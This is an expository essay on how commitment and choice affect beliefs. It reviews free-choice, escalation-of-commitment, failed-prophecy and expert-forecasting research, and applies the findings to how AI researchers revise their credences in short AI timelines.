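The racetrack studies belong to a larger body of research on what people think of an option after choosing it. In the first such experiment, reported in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956), women rated eight household articles, chose one of two to keep, and rated all eight again. Ratings of the chosen article tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall. Psychologists repeated this *free-choice* design for fifty years and treated the wider gap between the two ratings as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

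In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected options would widen even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that preferences influence both ratings and choices, and that ratings measure preferences imperfectly.

Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster one point above a lamp. These ratings are rough, and 75 of the people actually prefer the toaster by two points while the other 25 prefer the lamp by two points. The ratings are still right on average, because the average true gap is one point in the toaster's favour. Each person then chooses the item they actually prefer and rates both again, this time accurately.

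| Chosen article's lead over the rejected one | 75 who take the toaster | 25 who take the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | +1 | −1 |
| Second rating | +2 | +2 |
| Apparent change | +1 | +3 |

The average apparent change is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 points

although no one has changed her mind. The choice has merely sorted people by a preference that the first rating measured badly.

A control group that rates twice without choosing does not solve the problem in the usual analysis. Researchers typically dropped the roughly one in four participants who chose the article they had rated lower, because the control group had made no choice to compare. In the example, that leaves 75 people whose gap grew by a point, compared with a full control group whose gap did not grow.

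The same mistake affected experiments with children and monkeys. Suppose a child seems to like three stickers equally, picks A over B, and then has to choose between B and C. With no change of preference, she should pick B about a third of the time, rather than the half one might expect, because her preferences probably were not exactly equal to begin with. Three of the six possible orders put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B beats C in only one of these. Egan, Santos and Bloom had found that four-year-olds picked the rejected option 37% of the time and read this as evidence of dissonance.

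Chen and Risen tested their argument with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and the rest after it. The chosen prints moved up in the second ranking even among students who chose afterward, so their choice could not have caused the rise.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi dispute this proof. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, they show that the theorem is false in general, though it holds in a particular case. They also point out that the effect has appeared in experiments that should be free of the supposed flaw. The numerical example above still holds, because it needs only one set of preferences that produces the artefact.

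To avoid the artefact, experiments have to stop people's real preferences from determining what they choose. Sharot and colleagues (2010) had adults rate holiday destinations before and after a "blind" choice, in which participants picked an option without seeing what it was. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. Johansson and colleagues (2013) secretly swapped people's choices, so that participants believed they had chosen the option they had turned down, and found that this affected their later preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled the experiments that correct for the artefact and found an average effect size (d) of about 0.4. Choosing therefore seems to change liking, but by less than the uncorrected experiments implied.

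Choosing a gamble may not change how much people value it. *Does choice change preferences?* tested this with money lotteries, real payments and a method of randomising people's first choices without deceiving them. The large preregistered experiment found no sign that people came to prefer a lottery because they had chosen it before. This is only mildly reassuring about researchers who act on a short-timelines scenario, because a lottery's stated odds leave little to reinterpret, and no one can state the odds of short timelines. The result does suggest that findings about choices between holidays or art prints are a poor guide to how people judge risk.

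Two studies tested outside the laboratory whether casting a vote hardens a person's view of the candidate. *Sticking with Your Vote* (Mullainathan and Washington, 2009) compared Americans who had been just old enough to vote in a presidential election with those who had been just too young. Two years later, the older group's opinions were more polarised, which is consistent with such an effect. *Correcting Mistakes* (Elinder, 2009) used the same age limit in Sweden and the United States but measured attitudes just before elections, when attitudes best predict votes, and found no effect.

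The artefact could affect any attempt to measure belief drift by surveying AI researchers twice. Suppose that 100 researchers all give short timelines a 20% probability when they finish their doctorates. Half take jobs that depend on short timelines, and three years later they average 26%. The other half take different jobs and average 14%. This gap could appear even if nobody's beliefs changed, because the first answers were rough. Researchers who privately leaned higher than 20% would be more likely to take the first kind of job, and a more careful second answer would reveal that lean. Asking for a credence before people choose their work helps, but it removes the selection effect only if that first answer is precise.

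### Responsibility for a bad investment

Unlike a bettor, who learns within minutes whether he was right, an investor in a failing project gets bad news while he can still add money or walk away. Staw (1976) used this situation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* to study *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep investing in a course of action that is going badly.

Barry Staw had 240 students at the University of Illinois play an executive of a struggling company. Some decided whether its consumer or its industrial division should get $10 million for research and development. Others read that a colleague had already made this decision. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

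Students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw concluded that they were justifying their first decision. Almost fifty years later, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online, under a plan registered in advance (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025).

| Average given to the division funded first ($ million) | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
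|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| Own choice, good results | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Colleague's choice, bad results | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Colleague's choice, good results | 8.35 | 9.02 |

People again gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves (d = 0.41). But this time they gave less after bad results, not more, and having made the choice themselves increased the amount they gave no more after bad results than after good ones. That last comparison matters most because people only need to justify a choice when it fails. Participants who had chosen a failing division put most of the new money elsewhere.

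The part that did replicate may have the same flaw as the free-choice experiments. Participants who made the first decision presumably picked the division they thought had better prospects. Those who inherited a colleague's decision got one at random, which would have matched their own opinion only about half the time. Someone who liked the consumer division when she first read the case would probably later give it more money, whether or not anyone had asked her to choose. Responsibility could therefore appear to raise commitment without doing so. A person's original opinion does not explain why failure led Staw's students to give more money, but that finding did not replicate.

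*Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists two more replication attempts, one that failed and one that had mixed results.

Dhanda and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Wong and Kwong (2007). Participants imagined waiting for a bus that they expected soon, with a $10 bet on whether it would come in time. In one version they had made the bet themselves, and in the other a friend had made it and passed it on to them. In the original study, people were more willing to continue a bet they had started. The replication, with 568 Americans, found no such effect. It also found no effect of participants knowing that they would later find out whether the bus had come.

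### Continuing without believing

Even a reliable tendency to keep investing would not show that people had become more optimistic. In experiments by Arkes and Blumer, prior investment affected decisions much more than estimates of success. When students imagined that their airline had already spent $10 million on a radar-proof aircraft, 85% chose to spend the last million needed to finish it. When there was no earlier investment, 17% chose to spend a last million on such an aircraft, a difference of 68 percentage points. In the experiment on probabilities described earlier, prior investment raised the estimated chance of success by only 7 points.

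Some of those 7 points may be reasonable. A project that is 90% complete has already got past most of the technical problems that could stop a new one, and it could reach customers sooner.

In Arkes and Hutzel's experiment, the sunk cost likewise affected decisions (d of about 0.4) more than estimates (d of about 0.25). If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, as assumed earlier, the effect on estimates would raise the researcher's estimate from 20% to about 24%, and her decision weight from 56% to 61%.

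Students in that experiment also gave higher estimates after deciding than before. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that at least some of the optimism follows the decision. If so, an organisation that asks its staff for forecasts only after it has set its strategy will get inflated numbers, however carefully it asks. Better forecasts would be the remedy if the optimism came first and caused people to invest.

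A dislike of waste can explain why people continue even when their beliefs haven't changed. Arkes (1996) found that people will act against their own interest to avoid being wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication, reproduced two of the three studies it attempted. In one of the scenarios that replicated, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. A researcher with this motive would stay in her field because leaving would waste her training, and she could give that reason without claiming that AI timelines are short.

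The effect of sunk costs can also fade. Arkes and Blumer arranged for a theatre at Ohio University to give random discounts to people buying season tickets. During the first half of the season, those who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 of their five tickets on average, and those who had paid less used about 3.3. In the second half, the groups no longer differed reliably. If careers work the same way, the pressure to justify a sacrifice would be greatest in the first year or two. But researchers turn down other jobs every year, unlike theatregoers who buy a season ticket once, so each new sacrifice may renew the pressure.

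### Early draft picks and bad loans

Professionals with money at stake also seem to escalate their commitment. American basketball teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, and a team gives up more to pick a player early because early turns are more valuable. Staw and Hoang (*Sunk Costs in the NBA*, 1995) followed players drafted between 1980 and 1986. Early picks got more time on court than later picks with similar scoring, rebounding and other statistics. First-round picks also stayed in the league about three years longer than second-round picks.

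Teams may have had good reasons for this. Statistics do not capture everything a coach sees in training, and scouts may have picked a player early for talent that would take years to develop. Camerer and Weber (1999), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, therefore used newer data and controlled for more explanations, including observers' opinions of each player's ability before the draft. The effect remained but was clearly smaller.

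In a simple comparison, informed expectations looked like loyalty to a past expense, and accounting for those expectations reduced the effect. A study of AI researchers would have the same difficulty telling early insight from attachment to an early investment.

Playing time also measures action rather than belief. A coach may privately think an expensive player is mediocre and play him anyway because the owner and the fans want to see him. The money a bank sets aside for loans it thinks borrowers will not repay is a closer measure of belief, because it rests on a prediction. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more for bad loans and wrote more of them off.

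This fits the idea that the managers who approved the loans were too hopeful about them. However, a new manager has a reason to be pessimistic, because she can blame early losses on her predecessor and take credit for the recovery. The old manager may also have known that the loans were bad and preferred not to disclose it. So even the best field evidence cannot fully separate what professionals believe from what they are willing to report.

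### Skills, reputations and public dates

A researcher who stays with short timelines after losing some confidence in them may be making no mistake at all. Suppose that evidence lowers her credence from 20% to 10%. With a leverage of five, her decision weight should fall to

0.1 × 5 / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.4 ≈ 36%

But she now has six years of experience, and suppose it makes her twice as productive on problems specific to short timelines as she was when she began. Her leverage is then ten, and her decision weight is

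0.1 × 10 / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 53%

Her plans would be almost the same as when she started, although her credence had halved. Colleagues who noticed this might wrongly accuse her of ignoring the evidence. She can't recover the money and years she spent on the training, but she still has the skill and can count its full value when deciding what to do next.

She has other sound reasons to stay. Changing fields takes months in which she produces little. Collaborators may depend on her, and a field of a few dozen people may have nobody to replace her. If the evidence is still changing, it can be sensible to wait before giving up a position that would be hard to regain. She can test the decision by asking whether a stranger with her skills and contacts, but none of her history, would take the job today.

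All of these are reasons to keep working on the scenario and none is a reason to think it likely. Her skill belongs in the multiplier. If she finds herself arguing that timelines must be short because so many capable people have trained for them, she has moved it into the credence. (The career choices of capable people are some evidence about what they believe, but their training adds nothing to it.)

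Some skills depend on the scenario more than others. Expertise in training and testing large AI models would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in three years or thirty, but someone who has specialised in emergency plans for 2028 has more to lose if the scenario is wrong, and so more reason to come to believe it. Similarly, a machine-learning engineer whose skills are useful only for one approach to building AI has a reason to think that the approach will succeed, and perhaps that it is safe.

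Public forecasts create a different kind of investment. A researcher who announces that AI will replace most experts by 2029 has placed something like a bet to win, since her reputation gains if it happens and suffers if it does not. A researcher who publishes a 20% chance has not backed either outcome, and would barely be embarrassed if the replacement did not happen. She does best if about a fifth of her 20% forecasts come true. Publishing a probability should therefore put less pressure on her to become more confident in the scenario than naming a date would, provided that her audience remembers the number. If newspapers introduce her as the scientist who predicts an AI takeover, her reputation may come to depend on that prediction even though she gave only a probability.

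A columnist who has promised readers that AI will stay harmless for decades, or a company founder who has publicly ridiculed the danger, has committed to the opposite view. The racetrack findings suggest that any extra confidence could appear long before the outcome is known. How such people respond when their forecast fails is a separate question.

Shares in an AI company are not a sunk cost for an employee who is free to sell them. They give the employee a financial interest in the company's future, and a motive to think well of it, but only until they are sold. A reputation cannot be sold, and the nearest equivalent is to revise a forecast publicly while doing so would still do little harm to that reputation. This is easier for people who gave probabilities, because they can move from 20% to 12% without announcing that they were wrong.

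## A doomsday group after its prophecy failed

*When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) is the best-known account of what committed people do when a forecast fails. It describes a small group near Chicago that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers in December 1954. According to the book, the believers became more convinced and keener to win converts when neither came. Festinger used the group as an example when he published his theory of cognitive dissonance a year later. Critics of AI forecasters often compare them to this group when a predicted date passes. Archival research published in 2025 contradicts most of the book's account.

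### The story as the book tells it

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she reported messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The university dismissed Charles that December for promoting Martin's teachings. Other followers left jobs or studies, or gave away possessions. Festinger and colleagues joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

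According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit before the date and turned away most reporters. On 20 December the believers removed all the metal from their clothes and waited. Several appointed times passed without a saucer arriving. Early the next morning, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers then contacted the press themselves to share this "Christmas message", and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping that the aliens were only late.

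Festinger and colleagues explained the new openness as a way to reduce dissonance. The believers could not undo their sacrifices or pretend that the flood had come, but each convert would make the belief seem more credible. They did not expect this after every failed prophecy. They set five conditions:

1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how she acts.
2. She has done something because of it that is hard to undo.
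3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and she recognises that they have.
5. She has the support of other believers afterwards.

Conviction and sacrifice make the belief hard to drop, even when a clear refutation puts pressure on the believer to do so. On this account, a believer who faces the refutation alone will usually give up the belief, but one among friends may keep it and start recruiting.

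### Recruiting before the date

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with UFO magazines of the period and with Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of the researchers' notes. The book says that Laughead sent a letter about the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954, and that apparently none of them printed it. Kelly found the letter in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. The letter also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings.

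Martin had claimed since April that aliens wanted her to seek followers. In the researchers' notes, she complains that the police are watching her because of her work with high-school students, and says her job until the flood is to gather recruits. Even Laughead's dismissal, which the book presents as a sacrifice for his beliefs, resulted from recruiting.

Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker. Riecken did note "a great deal of proselytizing", but on 18 December, after the saucers had already failed to arrive at the first predicted time, so Festinger and colleagues could count it as a response to disappointment. Kelly objects that they chose the moment of failure to suit the theory. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for about an hour and a half. The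 book presents the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as a sign of new zeal. Kelly's objection is persuasive, because a claim that failure increased recruiting needs a fixed time for the failure.

The calls to the press after 21 December were a real change, but they have a simpler explanation. Newspapers had been mocking the group, and members had little reason to argue with reporters while they expected to leave the planet within days. Once they knew they were staying, it made sense to give their own version.

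### After the flood failed to come

After the prophecy failed, Martin and her followers accepted the Christmas message for at least a few days, and at a hideout after Christmas she still insisted that aliens had mingled with the onlookers outside her house. But an observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin later taught in California under the name Sister Thedra, and Kelly found no defence or description of the failed prediction in 24 volumes of her teachings.

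Kelly's claim that Martin recanted seems too strong. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, an article about Kelly's research, Ryan Whalen notes that Martin's remarks were closer to a spiritual reinterpretation than to a plain admission of error. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), a review of failed prophecies, opens with a message dated 1985 from "Mrs. Keech", the pseudonym for Martin in *When Prophecy Fails*. The message warns of raging floods and promises safety to those who obey, so she apparently still expected a flood, though no longer on the original date. Kelly also found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer on the word of a different psychic.

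The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to this deepening commitment to UFOs. Kelly replies that general belief in aliens does not count, because Festinger and colleagues' claim was about the failed prophecy. They did not expect the Millerites, who predicted Christ's return in 1844, to give up Christianity when he did not appear. Kelly's standard is a fair test of the book. But for understanding how people revise their beliefs, it matters that Martin and the Laugheads kept the method that had produced the failed prediction.

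### Brother Henry

According to The Debrief, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group's membership. Discover magazine estimates that the group had perhaps ten core members and another twenty sympathisers. In a group that small, the observers could hardly avoid influencing events, and Kelly's documents show that they often did so on purpose.

Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of God. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement by bringing it any kind of message. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, claimed to have dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and pretended to receive alien messages for another member. Martin cited the mysterious arrival of Williams and a fellow observer as independent confirmation of her teachings. Martin's conviction before the date was therefore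 partly a response to evidence, although the researchers had fabricated it, and to that extent it was not belief drift.

Riecken also helped bring about the scene that made the book famous. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken told him he had doubts and asked for help. Laughead answered that he had burned every bridge and turned his back on the world. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. By Festinger's account, Martin brightened at once and started writing the Christmas message.

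Laughead's statement is an unusually clear description of sunk commitment. But he was comforting Riecken, who he believed had a special spiritual role and who had just begged him for reassurance. Laughead may have meant what he said, or he may have said what he thought a wavering friend needed to hear. Nobody can know what he would have said, or what Martin would have written, if Riecken had stayed in his chair.

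Williams and her colleague Frank Nall helped turn away a psychologist who had come to check on the Laugheads' children. Williams told the psychologist about the secret study, and university officials who knew of it had her drop the case.

### What the archive settles

The documents show that the group recruited well before the flood date, that it fell apart soon afterwards, and that the researchers steered events they claimed to be observing. They show less about what members privately believed. Most of the followers remain unidentified, so Kelly could not trace what they came to think. Martin's later silence about the prediction may reflect embarrassment as much as disbelief. The group also had reasons to scatter besides loss of belief, including legal threats against Martin and the Laugheads, which Festinger and colleagues blamed for the movement's end.

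Kelly concludes that the misrepresentation was intentional. The notes support this at least for the recruiting, which the researchers recorded and then played down. Festinger's 1957 account is also hard to reconcile with the book. The book describes 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed and 18 could hardly be called members. A year later, Festinger wrote that the 25 to 30 people in Martin's group had believed completely.

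Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones defend the theory on other grounds. They point out that Festinger and colleagues named precise conditions under which conviction would grow after a failed prophecy, and that the theory never predicted that it would always grow or that the growth would last. They also cite a study by Batson (1975), in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed more strongly that he was. Readers were not randomly assigned to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

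Dissonance theory no longer depends on this case, because it now rests on thousands of experiments, whatever their problems. The defence helps the book less. If conviction may grow or shrink after a failed prophecy, and any growth may last only days, then a group that dissolves is compatible with the theory but is not evidence for it.

*Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Kelly's findings also affect "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that relied on the book. The essay argues that when events contradict a group's beliefs, the doubters leave first, so the group's average conviction rises. The same selection effect appeared in the earlier example of badly paid AI safety jobs. It does not depend on what happened in Martin's group, but it does require enough people to stay to form a group.

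### Other groups with failed dates

Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly did not find it. Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied a Christian sect whose members went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear attack. Balch and colleagues' *When the Bombs Drop* (1983) reports that 103 of the 135 people who entered stayed for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They did not try to win converts afterwards. Kelly also treats the case as evidence against lasting conviction, but staying that long while no bombs fell suggests that most members did not give up their belief easily.

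Balch and colleagues studied a Baha'i sect in Montana that expected nuclear war on 29 April 1980. According to Kelly's summary, the group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm when the prophecy failed. Some members carried on, and Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) followed the sect through further failed prophecies in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*. Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989) studied Jehovah's Witnesses and found that failed prophecies hurt recruiting, although the organisation survived.

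Melton nevertheless concluded that failed prophecies generally do not destroy religious groups, because few groups are built around a single prediction. Lorne Dawson agreed in a 1999 review that many survive. Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that this literature suffers from *survivorship bias*, a distortion caused by failures disappearing before anyone can count them. A sect that collapses in a month may leave researchers no members to interview or books to read, unlike one that lasts for decades.

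The distortion can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prophecies fail in 100 groups and that 20 of the groups survive. Scholars later find 18 of the 20 survivors but only 8 of the 80 that collapsed. The survival rate in the published cases is then

18 / (18 + 8) ≈ 69%

when the true rate is 20%. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose their groups before the dates arrive and report on all of them.

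Kelly also disputes how the reviews classified the groups they did find. Of five groups that Melton offered as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Both reviews counted Martin's group as a survivor. Even without correcting for missing cases, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* finds that groups most often end after a failed prophecy. Groups that base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better than those that depend on one person's revelations.

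None of this directly measures how strongly members believed. Members may stay for their friends after they stop believing, and former members may keep believing after the group dissolves.

### A missed date and a missed probability

Martin's group is therefore weak evidence that AI forecasters who miss a date will become more convinced, and no better evidence that they will revise their views sensibly. Martin and the Laugheads dropped one prediction but kept listening to supposed messages from space. A forecaster could likewise abandon a predicted date of 2029 and keep every assumption that led to it.

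The comparison is weakest for people who give probabilities. A researcher with a 20% credence in short timelines lacks the deep conviction that Festinger and colleagues required. Someone who has staked their reputation on a date comes closer to meeting the conditions. Even then, people may disagree about whether AI has replaced "most" experts, whereas everyone in Oak Park could tell that the flood had not come.

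A missed date should still count against a confident forecaster more than against a cautious one. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance that such AI would arrive within three years, another gave 20%, and it didn't arrive. The first had given that outcome a 10% chance and the second 80%, so by Bayes' rule the odds that the second has the better model of AI progress should rise by a factor of eight. If the AI had arrived, the odds would have moved towards the first by a factor of 4.5, and a sceptic who had given it a 1% chance would have done far worse than either.

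Sensible revision can also look like doubling down. Suppose the researcher gives a 20% chance that such AI arrives within three years, 30% that it arrives in the ten years after that, and 50% that it comes later or never. If three years pass without it, she should rule out the first period and rescale the rest. Her credence in the next ten years becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%

Her probability for the following period was 30% before she missed the date, and it has since risen without any bias. If she learned in those three years that progress was slower than she had assumed, the new figure should be lower. An outsider can distinguish this update from belief drift only if she published her probabilities for all three periods at the start.

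## Experts whose forecasts or findings were contradicted

Dorothy Martin's group included a doctor but nobody who made forecasts or tested theories for a living. AI researchers have more in common with political analysts and research psychologists, who are professionally expected to change their minds when the evidence changes. Two large studies have measured how much such people revise their beliefs. Political experts who relied on one big theory gave up little of it after a failed forecast. Psychologists who read the results of large replications did better, but still changed their beliefs less than a Bayesian calculation required.

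### Two decades of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years on the research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins writes in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that the 284 experts Tetlock studied typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

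The experts barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than a simple formula that assumes the recent past will continue. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own field made them more accurate. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, according to the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

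These results are weaker evidence against the experts than they seem. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper from the same project, says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and offered only plausible answers. Absurd forecasts, such as a million per cent growth, were not among the options, so the experts had little chance to show what they knew.

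Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock found that people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, whom he called *foxes*, were more accurate than people who apply one big idea to everything, whom he called *hedgehogs*.

He also measured how far the experts revised their views. Before an event, each expert said how likely it was if her own theory was right and if a rival theory was right, and how confident she was in her own. Bayes' rule then gives how much her confidence should change after the event. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that after a wrong forecast, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. After a correct forecast, foxes changed theirs by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

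The difference between 80% and 19% matters more than either figure alone. Suppose an expert is 50% confident in a theory that gives particular events a two-in-three chance, while the rival theory gives them one in three. One success and one failure should then leave the expert's confidence at 50%. The table applies LeCompte's percentages to alternating successes and failures.

| Confidence in the theory | Bayes' rule | Foxes | Hedgehogs |
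|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one success | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| After one success and one failure | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| After five of each | 50% | 49% | 87% |

The foxes are too cautious, but equally so in both directions, so they end up about where they should be. The hedgehogs become nearly certain based on a record no better than a coin toss. A safety researcher who revised her views as the hedgehogs do could come to expect short timelines even while following the evidence every day, and an engineer could similarly come to think that AI is safe.

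The study cannot show that commitment turns people into hedgehogs, because nobody assigned the experts a style of thinking. LeCompte reports that overconfident experts appeared more in the media. Fame may make it harder for experts to back down, or journalists may prefer bold predictions.

### "Almost happened" and "just off on timing"

Experts who had been wrong usually had an explanation. LeCompte lists seven, including that the predicted event nearly happened, that it would still happen later, that an unlikely shock had intervened, and that they had erred on the safe side. Some experts also claimed that nobody can predict politics. Collins notes that people who had been confident at the start sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end.

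Any of these explanations can be true. The separatists lost the 1995 Quebec referendum by about one percentage point, so an expert who had expected them to win could fairly say that they almost did, and a rival who had given them a 5% chance should have been uneasy. Experts who had expected the Communist Party to stay in power in the Soviet Union made a similar claim about the failed coup of August 1991, but there was no vote count to check it against.

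A fair forecaster would also excuse her opponents' near misses and admit when her own successes were narrow, but hardly any of Tetlock's experts did. According to Collins, many asked for leniency over their own near misses, but almost none suggested it for their rivals. LeCompte adds that the hedgehogs would have matched the foxes only if near misses had been given implausibly generous credit.

"Just off on timing" is legitimate to the extent that the forecaster had already given later dates a good share of her probability. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AI progress is fast, with a 50% chance each year that AI becomes able to replace most experts, or slow, with a 5% chance each year. Her overall chance for the coming year is 27.5%. If three years pass without it, her confidence in fast progress should fall from 50% to

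0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.95³) = 0.125 / 0.982 ≈ 13%

and her chance for the following year to about 11%. If she moves her date back by three years and still says 27.5%, she has treated three years of evidence as if it were nothing.

Bad luck is a more plausible explanation for one wrong forecast than for many. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses it. One defeat doesn't show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky, so the usual solution is to score many judgements together. If an expert correctly gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each, the probability that four or fewer happen is below 1%. Forecasts about AI are harder to score because they are seldom unrelated. Someone who overestimates the pace of progress may be wrong about ten benchmarks for that one reason, so the ten misses are closer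 to one mistake than to ten separate ones.

Forecasters who defend a failed prediction by saying they erred on the safe side are confusing a decision with a belief. A researcher who gave short AI timelines a 20% chance, but prepared for them because her work would have more influence if they were right, could still defend those preparations if a decade passed without the predicted advances. That influence would not justify telling everyone the chance was 60%. Tetlock tried adjusting forecasters' scores to favour cautious errors, and the hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, still scored worse than the more eclectic foxes.

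Errors of memory make all this harder to detect and correct. Many experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were.

### Imagining a future in detail

One of Tetlock's experiments is directly relevant to researchers who study AI scenarios. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed branches, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. According to Collins, the probabilities for the branches added up to 158% on average, and the more open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, did worse, at 209%.

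Experts found each branch plausible once they had pictured it. LeCompte reports that the effect was stronger for experts than for non-specialists, and stronger for scenarios of change than for the status quo. When Tetlock made the experts bring their total probabilities back to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, but foxes shifted towards the scenarios they had just imagined, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

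If everyone inflates every branch equally, rescaling repairs the damage. But a researcher on short timelines spends her days filling in only one side. Suppose she divides her 20% into detailed stories and inflates it by the average factor of 1.58, while the other 80% remains a single vague category. After rescaling, her credence in short timelines is

0.316 / (0.316 + 0.8) ≈ 28%

With the foxes' factor of 2.09 it would be 34%. The calculation assumes that the inflation found in one exercise applies to her subject and lasts, which nobody has shown. Still, the experts' estimates for Canada clearly show belief drift. She could guard against it by also writing equally detailed accounts of slow progress. A sceptical columnist who can describe ten ways AI could disappoint likewise needs to write detailed accounts of fast progress.

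### Psychologists and large replications

*Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) surveyed psychologists before and after large collaborations retested well-known findings. Each participant read summaries of three original studies and estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivial (*d* > 0.1). Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the replication results and answered again. The analysis included 1,096 people, all graduate students or more senior.

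McDiarmid also calculated what each person should have concluded, given how confident they had been at the start and how precise the replication was.

| Average probability that the effect is more than trivial | Before | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence should have fallen | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Confidence should have risen | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists made about 60% of the warranted reduction in their confidence, much like Tetlock's foxes, but only about 40% of the warranted increase. They therefore updated too little in general but, very unlike the hedgehogs, not in a way that protects a cherished belief.

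Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because the model assumes that participants trusted the replications as direct tests of the original effects, and they may have had doubts. But even when they gave a replication the highest possible ratings for quality and similarity, they ended at 17%, compared with 4% under the model. McDiarmid estimates that for their answers to be correct, their initial uncertainty would have to be 2.75 times narrower than the model assumed.

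Motivated reasoning does not seem to explain the rest. Before the results were out, half the participants predicted how they would respond to various outcomes, and they later changed their minds slightly more than they had predicted. Those who had believed most strongly in an effect did not clearly become more critical of the replication's methods after its results contradicted them.

How much participants wanted the finding to hold up, which they had rated on a five-point scale, made little difference either. Among people who began equally confident, each step on the scale was associated with a final estimate about two points higher. Moving from no preference to a strong one would therefore add about four points, compared with an average fall of 35. But the scale didn't measure whether participants had built their careers on the finding, so the result is weak evidence about people defending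 their own work.

People who claimed expertise in confirmation bias and motivated reasoning updated no more than others. Similarly, the experienced debaters knew about their bias and showed it anyway. People who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more.

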